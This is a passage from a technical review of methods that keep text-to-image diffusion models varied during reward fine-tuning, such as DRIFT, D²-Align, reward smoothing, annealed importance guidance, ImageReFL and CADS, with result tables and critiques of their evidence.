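Selection does better on reward and every measure of diversity, so the runs don't need to be matched on reward before comparing their diversity. A run that kept eight images at random would show how much of the improvement comes from choosing similar ones. Compared with generating only eight candidates, selection increases training time by 28%, from 401 to 513 seconds per epoch, mostly because it generates more images.

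DRIFT also adds noise to the prompt during training. If $e$ is the prompt's embedding and $n$ is Gaussian noise, the generator receives

$$\tilde e_t=\sqrt{w(t)}\,e+0.05\,\sqrt{1-w(t)}\,n$$

rescaled to the mean and standard deviation of the original embedding. Here $t$ runs from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. The weight $w$ is 0 at $t=1$, rises to 1 at $t=0.4$ and stays there. Halfway up this ramp, the noise is only about 5% as strong as the prompt (if the embedding's entries have a typical size of 1), so the prompt is hard to recognise only near the very beginning. Adding the noise during training increased variety even when the final model received clean prompts. Adding it only when generating images from the finished model made no noticeable difference.

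The last change adds a bonus to each image's reward equal to its average squared DreamSim distance to the other images in its group. The bonus is capped at 1 to limit the reward for extreme images. The average for the base Stable Diffusion 1.5 model is 0.748, so the cap affects mainly unusual images.

Instead of adding the bonus to the reward, DRIFT normalises the two separately within each group and then combines the advantages:

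$$\tilde A_i=A_i+\lambda A_i^{\text{div}}$$

with $\lambda=0.5$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 for 3.5. This avoids the scaling problem in DiverseGRPO, because both advantages have a standard deviation of 1 whatever the units of the reward. It also keeps the diversity term strong as images grow alike. The drawback is that an ugly image can benefit from being unusual. With $\lambda=0.5$, an image one standard deviation below average on reward and two above average on distance has a combined advantage of zero, so the update doesn't discourage it. GARDO avoids this because its diversity factor affects only images with a positive advantage.

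### Does the bonus leave the best model unchanged?

Liu and colleagues present a theorem stating that the bonus doesn't change which policies are optimal. It relies on potential-based reward shaping, a technique from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). Every state gets a number called its potential, here its diversity $d$, and each step earns the change in potential:

$$\gamma\,d(x_{t-1})-d(x_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. Over a full denoising path, the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

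$$\gamma^T d(x_0)-d(x_T)=\gamma^T d(x_0)$$

because Liu and colleagues set the diversity of the starting noise to zero.

The guarantee depends on a model that gains reward by entering a state with a high potential losing the same amount when it leaves. But the model never leaves the finished image, so it keeps the last gain. For a process that ends, the guarantee therefore needs the potential to be zero at the end, or at least the same for every final state. DRIFT's potential differs between finished images, so it doesn't meet this condition.

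A diversity bonus can rank an image above one with a higher reward. Suppose one image has a reward of 0.9 and a distance of 0.2 from the rest of its group, and another has a reward of 0.8 and a distance of 0.6. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\gamma=1$, their totals are 1.0 and 1.1.

The proof goes wrong at the same point. It subtracts $\lambda d$ from the expected future reward of every state, including the finished image, which has no future reward with or without the bonus.

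The theorem would apply if the final potential were set to zero, but the bonus would then be useless. Every path would have the same total bonus, zero, and GRPO would subtract it out.

The potential also depends on the other images in the group, not only on the image's own state. A watercolour gets a large bonus among seven photographs and a small one among seven watercolours, so its potential changes as the model changes. You could treat the whole group as one state, but the problem at the end would remain. Clipping and separate normalisation depart further from the theorem's assumptions.

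The bonus may still be worth using. With reward alone, the optimum can be a single image, so a method that preserves variety should change that optimum. Passaro and colleagues' analysis makes this change explicit by adding the diversity term to the reward in the reward-weighted distribution, which shifts the optimum. In practice, the theorem is wrong about how $\lambda$ affects reward. A larger value trades reward for variety, and Liu and colleagues' own experiments show that an overly large one holds back the main reward.

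### DRIFT's results

Liu and colleagues compared DRIFT with the other methods on 40 prompts. These are the results with PickScore as the reward.

| Base model | Method | Reward | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.557 | 0.419 | 0.109 | 0.296 | 44.2 |
| | GARDO | 0.618 | 0.457 | 0.126 | 0.267 | 42.1 |
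| | DiverseGRPO | 0.653 | 0.450 | 0.124 | 0.274 | 41.4 |
| | DRIFT | 0.919 | 0.570 | 0.143 | 0.297 | 44.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.711 | 0.397 | 0.108 | 0.090 | 38.9 |
| | GARDO | 0.854 | 0.444 | 0.118 | 0.139 | 43.1 |
| | DiverseGRPO | 0.859 | 0.440 | 0.114 | 0.127 | 42.6 |
| | DRIFT | 0.913 | 0.469 | 0.124 | 0.172 | 44.0 |

DRIFT has the highest reward and the highest diversity on both base models. Its DreamSim diversity is 25% higher than the best rival's on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 6% higher on 3.5. The paper's headline gains are larger because they average over all the baselines, including plain GRPO. The largest, an 81% gain in recall on Stable Diffusion 3.5, comes from comparing small recall values. Against GARDO, the recall gain is 24%.

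With HPSv2 as the reward, DRIFT again has the highest reward and DreamSim diversity. However, DiverseGRPO has a higher Vendi score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (48.7 versus 45.9), and GRPO with a KL penalty has slightly higher recall on Stable Diffusion 3.5 (0.090 versus 0.088). On longer lists of prompts, DRIFT still leads in reward and DreamSim diversity, and the baselines that beat it on recall or Vendi score do so only slightly.

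The results are less favourable on FID, which measures drift from the base model. Liu and colleagues computed it on the longer lists of prompts (100 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 200 for 3.5).

| Method | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, HPSv2 | SD 3.5, PickScore | SD 3.5, HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 18.1 | 16.8 | 42.4 | 47.9 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 19.0 | 16.8 | 31.5 | 60.3 |
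| GARDO | 24.1 | 20.2 | 37.6 | 43.5 |
| DiverseGRPO | 20.9 | 15.8 | 36.5 | 42.3 |
| DRIFT | 22.1 | 18.8 | 36.3 | 44.5 |

On average, DRIFT's FID is 3.7% and 2.3% worse than the baselines' on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 5.3% and 8.8% better on Stable Diffusion 3.5. In every column, at least one baseline stays closer to the base model. A model that gains more reward usually drifts further, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but DRIFT's variety is partly different from the base model's.

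On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT reaches a PickScore reward of 0.919 while also optimizing for variety, compared with 0.593 for plain GRPO, which optimizes only PickScore. More varied groups may help the model find better images. The baselines may also have been trained too briefly or with poor settings. As with the GRPO runs, each setting has one random seed and no held-out preference or fidelity score, so we can't tell how much of the higher PickScore reflects better images.

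The DiverseGRPO results are easier to trust because a rival group with no reason to favor the method found something similar. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with PickScore, DiverseGRPO's DreamSim diversity was 17% higher than plain GRPO's, close to the 19% its developers reported.

### Testing with the metric used in training

DRIFT and DiverseGRPO both train on DreamSim distances and also use DreamSim to measure the diversity they report. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from differences that increase DreamSim distance but that people would hardly notice.

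Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and add three other diversity metrics, but these are only partly independent of DreamSim. CLIP is one of the three networks in DreamSim, so changes that increase DreamSim distances are likely to increase CLIP distances too. Recall and the Vendi score use different formulas, which protects against quirks of averaging, but Liu and colleagues don't name the embeddings they used for them. FID uses Inception, which is separate from DreamSim, but it doesn't measure variety.

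You can still look for signs of overfitting by comparing the percentage of the base model's diversity that remains under each metric. These percentages come from the PickScore experiments.

| Base model | Method | DreamSim diversity kept | CLIP diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GRPO | 51% | 41% |
| | DRIFT | 76% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GRPO | 58% | 46% |
| | DRIFT | 73% | 58% |

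On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT adds 25 percentage points of diversity as measured by DreamSim but only 12 as measured by CLIP. This is consistent with part of the gain being specific to DreamSim, the metric used in training. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the gains are about 14 and 13 points, so there is little sign of that effect. The gap on 1.5 may also arise because CLIP misses some real variety, since it tends to overlook colour.

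In DRIFT's ablations, prompt noise alone, which doesn't use DreamSim, raised DreamSim diversity by 9% and CLIP diversity by 15% over GRPO at a similar reward. The DreamSim bonus alone raised them by 50% and 29%. It also raised recall by 49%, about as much as all three components together, so it probably restores some kinds of image that GRPO loses. But the full method's 84% gain in DreamSim diversity probably overstates the improvement people would see.

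DiverseGRPO's lower FID shows that the model stayed closer to the base model by a measure it wasn't trained on. But the early-step penalty directly limits how far the model moves from the base model, so we can't infer much about the DreamSim bonus from this result.

Passaro and colleagues' MMD reward measures distances between the generator's own compressed images and uses no separate image network, so DreamSim remains independent of the training signal. The 9% gain in diversity on GenEval came from this version.

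If you want to keep a DreamSim bonus, you can test how much of the gain is overfitting to DreamSim by training one model with that bonus and another with a DINOv2 bonus, then scoring both with both metrics at the same reward. If each model leads only on the metric it was trained on, most of its advantage is probably overfitting. If both beat plain GRPO on the metric they weren't trained on, the extra variety is more likely to be real.

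## Correcting the reward model

A diversity bonus leaves the original reward unchanged. If the reward model scores glossy images too highly, a generator trained on it will still drift towards gloss, and the bonus can only slow the drift. Another approach is to change the reward so that gloss no longer raises an image's score.

### D²-Align: shifting the prompt's embedding

Chen and colleagues noticed that HPSv2.1 gave a high score to an oily, heavily rendered image even though the prompt specified minimalism. Adding a word such as "realistic" to the prompt lowered the scores of glossy images. No single word suits every prompt, so their fine-tuning method, D²-Align, learns a vector $b$ to lower those scores instead.

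HPSv2.1 scores an image by the cosine similarity between its embedding $i$ and the prompt's embedding $e$. D²-Align makes two shifted copies of the prompt's embedding, $e_+$ and $e_-$, by adding and subtracting $b$ and rescaling the results to length one. It then combines them:

$$\tilde e=e_-+1.5\,(e_+-e_-),\qquad r_{\text{corrected}}=\cos(i,\tilde e)$$

If $b$ is short, $\tilde e$ is approximately $e+2b_\perp$, where $b_\perp$ is the component of $b$ perpendicular to $e$. The corrected reward is then roughly the old score plus a bonus for images whose embeddings point along $b$.

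Training has two stages:

1. Freeze the generator, score its images, and adjust $b$ for 3,000 steps to raise their corrected scores.
2. Freeze $b$, and train the generator for 20 steps by backpropagating the corrected reward.

Chen and colleagues describe $b$ as a correction for the reward model's bias. But the first stage only raises the scores of the base model's own images, without using human ratings or examples of overrated images, so $b$ should point roughly towards the average embedding of those images, apart from whatever the prompts already account for. The correction would then reward images for resembling the base model's average image, much as a KL penalty discourages moving away from the base model. It would cancel a bias towards glossy images only if the base model's images were less glossy than the ones HPSv2.1 scores highest. You could test this explanation by computing the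 average embedding directly and using it in place of $b$.

### What the correction changed

All the runs below fine-tune FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1. The last four columns are DivGenBench scores, and a lower identity score means more varied faces. SRPO is an earlier method that also trains for 20 steps, but without the learned vector.

| Model | HPSv2.1 | CLIPScore | GenEval | Identity | Style | Layout | Tone |
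|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.310 | 0.315 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.302 | 0.623 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.323 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.293 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO with the learned vector | 0.319 | 0.311 | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

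D²-Align does better than the base model on every metric except GenEval. DanceGRPO trained for 300 steps and reached a higher reward than D²-Align, so comparing the final models isn't quite fair. But D²-Align has better diversity scores than both the base model and the final DanceGRPO model in the table, and an earlier DanceGRPO checkpoint with a reward of 0.343 would probably score between those two.

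Some of D²-Align's variety may come from the short training or the way it computes gradients rather than the learned vector, since SRPO is also more varied than the base model on three of the four diversity scores. Chen and colleagues ran D²-Align with the uncorrected reward and with hand-picked words, and report that the learned vector did best on every metric they plotted.

The last two rows are a cleaner test of the vector because only the reward differs. With the corrected reward, DanceGRPO recovers nearly all of its lost GenEval score, and its diversity is at or above the base model's. However, its gain in HPSv2.1 shrinks from 0.051 to 0.009.

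A mixture of 18% ordinary DanceGRPO images and 82% base-model images would match the corrected run's HPSv2.1 score of 0.319. The mixture would have a CLIPScore of 0.311, a GenEval score of 0.638 and an aesthetic score of 6.36, compared with 0.311, 0.641 and 6.35 for the corrected run. On these measures, a much shorter DanceGRPO run might have done about as well. The correction may still have helped diversity, since the corrected run's style, layout and tone scores are all higher than the base model's. Comparing it with an ordinary DanceGRPO checkpoint at the same reward would show whether the correction does more than shorter training.

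People liked D²-Align's images. Chen and colleagues showed 20 people the outputs of five models for 100 ordinary prompts. An even split would give each model 20% of the votes, but D²-Align received 48.2% for overall preference, 61.7% for detail, 52.2% for matching the prompt and 29.0% for colour. On the DivGenBench prompts, it received 37.3% for style and 35.2% for identity. For tone, it received 33.7%, a fairly small lead over the base model's 26.7%.

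These results are about a model giving every prompt the same look. Only the layout score compares images generated from the same prompt, and Chen and colleagues don't report LPIPS or DreamSim distances. D²-Align may therefore keep a Rococo fire hydrant looking Rococo without making sixteen images from one wolf prompt any more varied.

### Smoothing a sharp reward

Reward models can respond strongly to changes in an image that people hardly notice. Image classifiers have the same weakness, and attackers exploit it by following the classifier's gradient to find tiny pixel changes that alter its prediction. ReFL and DRaFT follow a reward model's gradient in much the same way, so they can train a generator to make changes that raise the score without improving the picture.

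Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, try to prevent this with a method they call RSA-FT. It replaces an image's reward with the lowest reward among all images within a small distance $\rho$:

$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta)\;\approx\; r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

The approximation takes one step in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. Suppose two images score 0.30 and 0.32, and this step lowers the first score by 0.01 and the second by 0.05. The smoothed rewards are 0.29 and 0.27, so the first image now ranks higher, because the second image's lead depended on details that a tiny change could destroy.

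RSA-FT does the same with the generator's weights. It moves them slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Each update therefore needs the gradient twice, which should roughly double the computation.

To test the idea, Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on HPSv2 and measured how far the reward dropped after such a step, which they call the reward's sharpness. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. But these measurements were all taken during training, so anything that got worse over time would also correlate with sharpness. The results with and without smoothing are better evidence.

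The table shows results with DRTune, a method related to ReFL that computes gradients at only about a tenth of the denoising steps. HPSv2 is the reward, so PickScore and ImageReward are held out.

| Generator | HPSv2.1, without → with smoothing | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 32.36 → 33.74 | 22.78 → 22.94 | 1.095 → 1.208 |
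| Stable Diffusion 3 | 31.31 → 31.86 | 22.33 → 22.41 | 1.162 → 1.212 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 29.99 → 30.25 | 22.59 → 22.67 | 0.926 → 0.961 |

(The main results list the smoothed Stable Diffusion 1.5 model's ImageReward as 1.452, but the text and the ablation both give 0.903.)

Smoothing raised all the scores, though some only barely. On Stable Diffusion 3, DRTune without smoothing lowered PickScore from the base model's 22.40, and smoothing only brought it back to 22.41. The largest gain was for AlignProp, which backpropagates through a random number of final steps. Its HPSv2.1 score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 24.93 to 32.02. But ReFL reached 34.95 without smoothing, so the AlignProp baseline had probably trained poorly.

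The reward also rises in every row. If smoothing only stopped the generator from exploiting the reward model, you would expect the training score to fall, as it did when DanceGRPO used the learned vector. Smoothing probably also improves the optimisation, which is useful but makes it harder to tell how much reward hacking the method prevents.

When 17 people compared the images, the smoothed models won 57% to 68% of the votes on visual quality and prompt match, across two generators and two training methods. Kim and Sim call the study supporting evidence only, because it is too small for firm conclusions.

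*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* didn't measure diversity, but its appendix reports the FID between the fine-tuned and base models' images. Smoothing the reward lowered the FID from 76.4 to 48.7 with ReFL but raised it from 88.8 to 92.9 with DRTune. Neither result shows whether the images for one prompt became more alike.

Smoothing is unlikely to prevent diversity collapse. In the wolf example, the reward model scores fantasy paintings above watercolours and photographs. Tiny pixel changes don't turn a fantasy painting into a photograph, so a smoothed reward would rank these styles in the same order, and the generator would still drift towards fantasy paintings.

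### Training on several rewards at once

A second reward can help if it gives low scores to images that the first scores too highly. Chen and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO once on HPSv2.1 alone and once on HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore together.

| Score | Base model | HPSv2.1 alone | HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| CLIPScore | 0.315 | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.636 |
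| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.703 | 1.744 |
| Identity (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.276 |
| Style | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.133 |
| Layout | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.506 |
| Tone | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.316 |

Adding the second reward removed 42% of the gain in HPSv2.1, but CLIPScore recovered completely and GenEval recovered 82% of what it had lost. Mixing in enough base-model images to reach the same HPSv2.1 score would have given a GenEval score of only 0.578, so the second reward did more than weaken the effect of the first.

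Faces were again as varied as the base model's, but the style, layout and tone scores recovered only about two thirds of their losses. This model scores about as well as the base model or better on CLIPScore, GenEval and ImageReward. Only the diversity scores show that its images for different prompts still look too similar.

The same pair of rewards worked less well with DanceGRPO. Its CLIPScore fell from 0.293 to 0.286, even though CLIPScore was now one of the rewards, and its style score fell from 0.130 to 0.108. The weights on the two rewards may have been wrong for this method. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, say that tuning such weights is resource-intensive. They also argue that pushing every reward towards one common target can cause reward hacking, because different rewards have different upper limits. If no picture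 for a prompt can score above 0.30 without exploiting flaws in the reward, the generator can reach a target of 0.35 only by exploiting them.

Liang and colleagues handle the difference in reward scales within the critic, the network that PPO uses to predict the final reward. Their critic starts as a copy of the image generator, so it can process half-finished images directly. It has a separate small output for each reward, which lets it learn each reward's scale. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing these with a single shared output lowered the GenEval score from 0.499 to 0.424 and HPSv2.1 from 0.344 to 0.314.

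Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium was trained on CLIPScore, HPSv2.1 and GenEval, weighted equally. Each score in the third column comes from a separate model trained with the critic on that reward alone.

| Reward | Base model | Critic, that reward alone | Critic, all three | GRPO, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.228 | 0.303 | 0.277 | 0.280 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.175 | 0.364 | 0.313 | 0.339 |
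| GenEval | 0.201 | 0.976 | 0.924 | 0.771 |

Training on all three rewards kept 93% of the GenEval gain, 73% of the HPSv2.1 gain and 66% of the CLIPScore gain. The joint run had the same 300 iterations but divided its prompts among three datasets, so shorter training on each task may explain some of the shortfall.

Liang and colleagues rank the methods by the sum of the three scores, which puts their critic ahead of GRPO by 1.51 to 1.39. GenEval has the most influence on that sum because it can rise by nearly 0.8, while CLIPScore rises by less than 0.1. If you divide each gain by the gain from training the critic on that reward alone, the averages are almost equal, at 77.4% for the critic and 76.8% for GRPO. The critic gets more objects right, but GRPO has the higher preference score.

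Training on GenEval alone produced images with missing backgrounds. Liang and colleagues show only example images as evidence that a preference reward restores the backgrounds, and they don't measure diversity. They report that the shortcuts can return if training continues long enough, so they still recommend early stopping. Anyone copying the setup may want to check which rewards apply to which images. Each prompt in their dataset carries a single reward type, so HPSv2.1 may never have scored the images made for GenEval's prompts. Scoring every image with both rewards would penalise a blank background more directly.

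### When an accurate reward still narrows the output

Corrected rewards, smoothed rewards and weighted sums of rewards are still fixed functions with their own top-scoring images, so Jena and colleagues' argument that maximising a reward leads to collapse applies to all of them. D²-Align's high diversity after 20 steps doesn't contradict this, because the argument concerns the end of optimisation.

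An image generator can apparently lose variety even when its reward has no false preference for one style. When He and colleagues trained a baseline for GARDO with plain GRPO on GenEval, which isn't meant to judge style, the diversity of images from the same prompt fell by 28%. This isn't quite a test of a correct reward, because GenEval's detector makes mistakes, but most of its known errors concern whether objects are present rather than style.

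Selecting for reward can make a generator's images less varied even when its weights don't change. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) considers methods that generate several images together and copy the more promising ones partway through. Fewer distinct candidates survive as these methods favour reward more strongly, however accurate the reward is. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the method with the highest reward had the lowest diversity.

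Comparing the corrected and uncorrected models at the same held-out preference score shows what a correction has done in a particular run. The comparison should cover how much style and tone vary across prompts that ask for different looks, as well as DreamSim diversity within each prompt. If only the variation across prompts increases, the correction has removed a house style but not the collapse within prompts, and the run still needs a KL penalty or a diversity bonus.

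## Restoring variety when images are generated

If a fine-tuned model's images have become too alike, you can change how it generates them instead of retraining it. Most methods for doing this act on the early denoising steps, which largely determine what an image will show.

### What the early steps decide

Suppose a generator makes only two pictures, equally often, and we represent them by the numbers −1 and 1. A noisy picture is $x_t=\sqrt a\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $a$ rises from nearly 0 to 1 during sampling. The probability that it will end as picture 1 is

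$$P(x_0=1\mid x_t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\sqrt a\,x_t/(1-a)}}$$

For $x_t=0.5$, this is 53% at $a=0.01$, 80% at $a=0.5$ and 99.99% at $a=0.9$. The sampler can still reach either picture early on, but near the end it can only refine the one it has. Jena and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a distribution with two clusters.

An image generator's early steps determine the layout, pose and background, and its later steps add texture and detail. If fine-tuning has made the model produce the same layout every time, the base model can run the early steps and the fine-tuned model can run the later ones.

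### Annealed importance guidance

Annealed importance guidance (AIG), from Jena and colleagues, runs both models at every step and averages their predictions:

$$f_{\text{AIG}}=\gamma(t)\,f_{\text{base}}+\big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,f_{\text{tuned}},\qquad \gamma(t)=1-\left(\frac{T-t}{T}\right)^{p}$$

Here $t$ runs from $T$ at pure noise to 0 at the finished image, and a larger $p$ keeps the base model's weight, $\gamma$, high for longer. The table shows $\gamma$.

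| Share of sampling completed | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

AIG's name comes from annealed importance sampling, which moves gradually from an easy distribution to a harder one. The last distribution in AIG's sequence is the fine-tuned model's own, so a sampler that converged fully at every step would still produce collapsed images. Variety survives because the late steps make only small changes to an existing layout.

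Jena and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL with DRaFT-1 on PickScore or HPSv2. They compared AIG with a KL penalty and with LoRA scaling, which multiplies the added LoRA weights by a number between 0 and 1 when generating images. For 40 prompts with 50 images each, they computed recall, FID and a new measure called spectral distance:

$$\sum_i\big(\lambda_i^{\text{base}}-\lambda_i^{\text{tuned}}\big)^2$$

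The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of each model's Inception features. Unlike FID, spectral distance doesn't penalise shifting all the images to a new style, as long as they remain equally spread out. But it also ignores which features vary, so variety in grain could replace variety in pose without changing the distance.

With PickScore as the reward, AIG had the best trade-off between reward and diversity on both generators, but its lead was smaller with HPSv2. The KL baseline may have been weaker than necessary, because training passed the penalty's gradient back through only the last denoising step, long after the steps that set the layout.

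In the user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes on sets of nine images from AIG and from plain DRaFT. They preferred AIG for diversity and quality, and its images matched their prompts about as well as DRaFT's. The preference held for all four combinations of generator and reward, and when each person was given equal weight. This is good evidence that people notice the restored variety, but the study didn't include LoRA scaling, a KL penalty or an earlier DRaFT checkpoint, any of which might also have beaten plain DRaFT.

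AIG doesn't remove a house style, because the fine-tuned model still controls the late steps, which set the style. On prompts for photographs, the fine-tuned models made rather cartoonish images, and AIG had a slightly lower CLIPScore than LoRA scaling. Jena and colleagues warn that AIG needs a high-reward image close to each layout the base model chooses. One usually exists when the reward concerns style, but if the base model draws two dogs instead of three, the late steps can't easily add the third.

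### ImageReFL: switching models partway

*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule called combined generation. The base model handles every step before a chosen switch point, and the fine-tuned model handles the rest. Moving the switch point later increases diversity but usually lowers quality.

Ordinary ReFL training doesn't prepare a model well for taking over from the base model partway through generation. During training, the model generates the whole image itself, so it can make most of its reward gains in the early steps. Those gains are lost when the base model runs the early steps instead. In the experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an ordinary ReFL model needed to run at least 30 of the 40 steps to produce high-quality images.

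ImageReFL therefore trains the late steps to improve images that the fine-tuned model didn't start:

1. Take a real photograph with its caption, and add noise up to an intermediate level.
2. Denoise it with the model being trained, and score the result.
3. Backpropagate the reward through the final step only.
4. Add the ordinary noise-prediction loss, so that the model doesn't forget how to denoise.
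5. After every three such updates, do one ordinary ReFL update that starts from pure noise.

With HPSv2.1 as the reward, a model trained this way needs only the last 10 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the last 5 on Stable Diffusion XL. Diversity is the average cosine distance between DINO embeddings of images from the same prompt.

| Generator | Method | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Diversity |
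|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ReFL | 37.80 | 1.163 | 29.81 | 0.172 |
| | ReFL with AIG | 36.07 | 1.024 | 29.56 | 0.231 |
| | ReFL with combined generation | 36.83 | 1.070 | 30.10 | 0.220 |
| | ImageReFL | 37.00 | 1.178 | 30.37 | 0.220 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | ReFL | 39.31 | 1.475 | 31.96 | 0.153 |
| | ReFL with AIG | 37.48 | 1.295 | 31.86 | 0.233 |
| | ReFL with combined generation | 37.02 | 1.445 | 33.69 | 0.232 |
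| | ImageReFL | 37.00 | 1.519 | 33.59 | 0.212 |

Combined generation raised ReFL's diversity by 28% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 51% on XL, without further training. The results don't include the base models, so they don't show how much of the original variety came back, or whether mixing in some base-model images would have done as well.

On Stable Diffusion XL, AIG and combined generation produce equally diverse images, but combined generation has much higher ImageReward and CLIPScore. When the same generator is fine-tuned with PickScore as the reward, combined generation beats AIG on diversity, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIPScore. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, AIG produces slightly more varied images and combined generation produces better ones, so neither is clearly ahead. Sorokin and colleagues tested only one value of $p$ for AIG in these comparisons, and a different value might have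 done better.

ImageReFL's special training clearly helps on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where ImageReFL matches combined generation on diversity and beats it on the other three scores. On Stable Diffusion XL, ImageReFL has a higher ImageReward than combined generation but 9% less diversity, so the training may not improve the trade-off between the two.

Twenty people also compared ImageReFL with ordinary ReFL. Across the four combinations of generator and reward, ImageReFL's win rate was 69% to 77% for diversity and 52% to 71% for matching the prompt. For attractiveness, it won about 70% in three combinations but only 46% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1. ImageReFL used the base model for the early generation steps in this study, so we can't tell from the votes how much of the difference came from its training and how much from switching models.

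### CADS: blurring the prompt at first

Condition-annealed sampling (CADS), introduced by Sadat and colleagues in 2023, needs only one model. It uses the same kind of formula as DRIFT's prompt noise, but only when generating images. The generator starts with random noise in place of the prompt's embedding, and the embedding gradually replaces the noise. Each image gets different noise, so the early steps can produce different layouts before the prompt takes full effect. If a layout doesn't suit the prompt, the later steps may be unable to fix it.

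Liu and colleagues include CADS in their main comparison.

| Generator | Sampling | DreamSim diversity | PickScore reward | HPSv2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Ordinary | 0.748 | 0.265 | 0.302 |
| | CADS | 0.781 | 0.232 | 0.263 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Ordinary | 0.647 | 0.173 | 0.232 |
| | CADS | 0.687 | 0.157 | 0.217 |

CADS increased the diversity of the two generators by 4% and 6% and slightly lowered both rewards. Liu and colleagues almost certainly ran it on the base models, because its diversity scores are identical in the PickScore and HPSv2 halves of the comparison. Two separately fine-tuned models would be very unlikely to produce identical scores.

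This means the results don't show whether CADS can restore variety after a collapse, or that it is worse than fine-tuning at balancing reward and diversity. The low reward comes mostly from the base model. GRPO raised the PickScore reward on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 0.327, about ten times as much as CADS lowered it. CADS still needs to be tested on the GRPO model. It may have little effect there, since DRIFT's weaker prompt noise made no noticeable difference when added only at generation.

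### Feature self-guidance

A method from June 2026 pushes images apart inside the network. Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, generate a batch of $N$ images together and take the internal features $h_i$ of each image after an early block of the network. They measure how similar the images are with

$$\mathcal G=\ln\Big(\text{average over } i,j \text{ of } e^{\cos(h_i,h_j)/\tau}\Big)$$

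and move the features in the direction that lowers $\mathcal G$. On FLUX.1-dev, they do this 30 times at each of the early steps, then pass the features through the same block again to bring them closer to values the network normally produces. The rest of the network receives a blend of 40% reprocessed and 60% dispersed features. None of this requires backpropagating through the whole network, so it takes little time.

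The evaluation used GenEval's prompts, with eight images per prompt. Group Inference, one of the baselines, starts with 128 candidates and keeps eight that are varied and faithful to the prompt.

| Sampling on FLUX.1-dev | DreamSim distance | CLIPScore | PickScore | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.27 | 32.4 | 23.37 | 1.59 |
| CADS | 0.69 | 18.1 | 18.34 | 1.59 |
| Group Inference | 0.37 | 32.4 | 23.28 | 4.55 |
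| Feature self-guidance | 0.40 | 32.1 | 22.92 | 1.70 |

Feature self-guidance raised the DreamSim distance by nearly half and lowered CLIPScore only slightly. The method never uses DreamSim, so the gain doesn't come from optimising the metric. Group Inference produced slightly less varied images by this measure but kept PickScore higher. The benefit depends on the generator, and on Qwen-Image the DreamSim distance rose only from 0.37 to 0.38.

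CADS did badly because it added far too much noise to the prompts for this model, and the images largely ignored them. On FLUX.2 [klein], it cut CLIPScore from 33.8 to 19.0 and the DreamSim distance from 0.19 to 0.09, so too much prompt noise can make images more alike. CADS's settings need tuning for each generator, using a fidelity score to check the results.

Bhat and colleagues tested the method on released generators without first fine-tuning them on a reward, so their experiments don't show whether it can reverse diversity collapse. A collapsed model might turn even well-separated early features into the same picture. The method is easy to try, but it works only on images generated together, so it can't help when users request them one at a time.

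### Raising the reward by sampling alone

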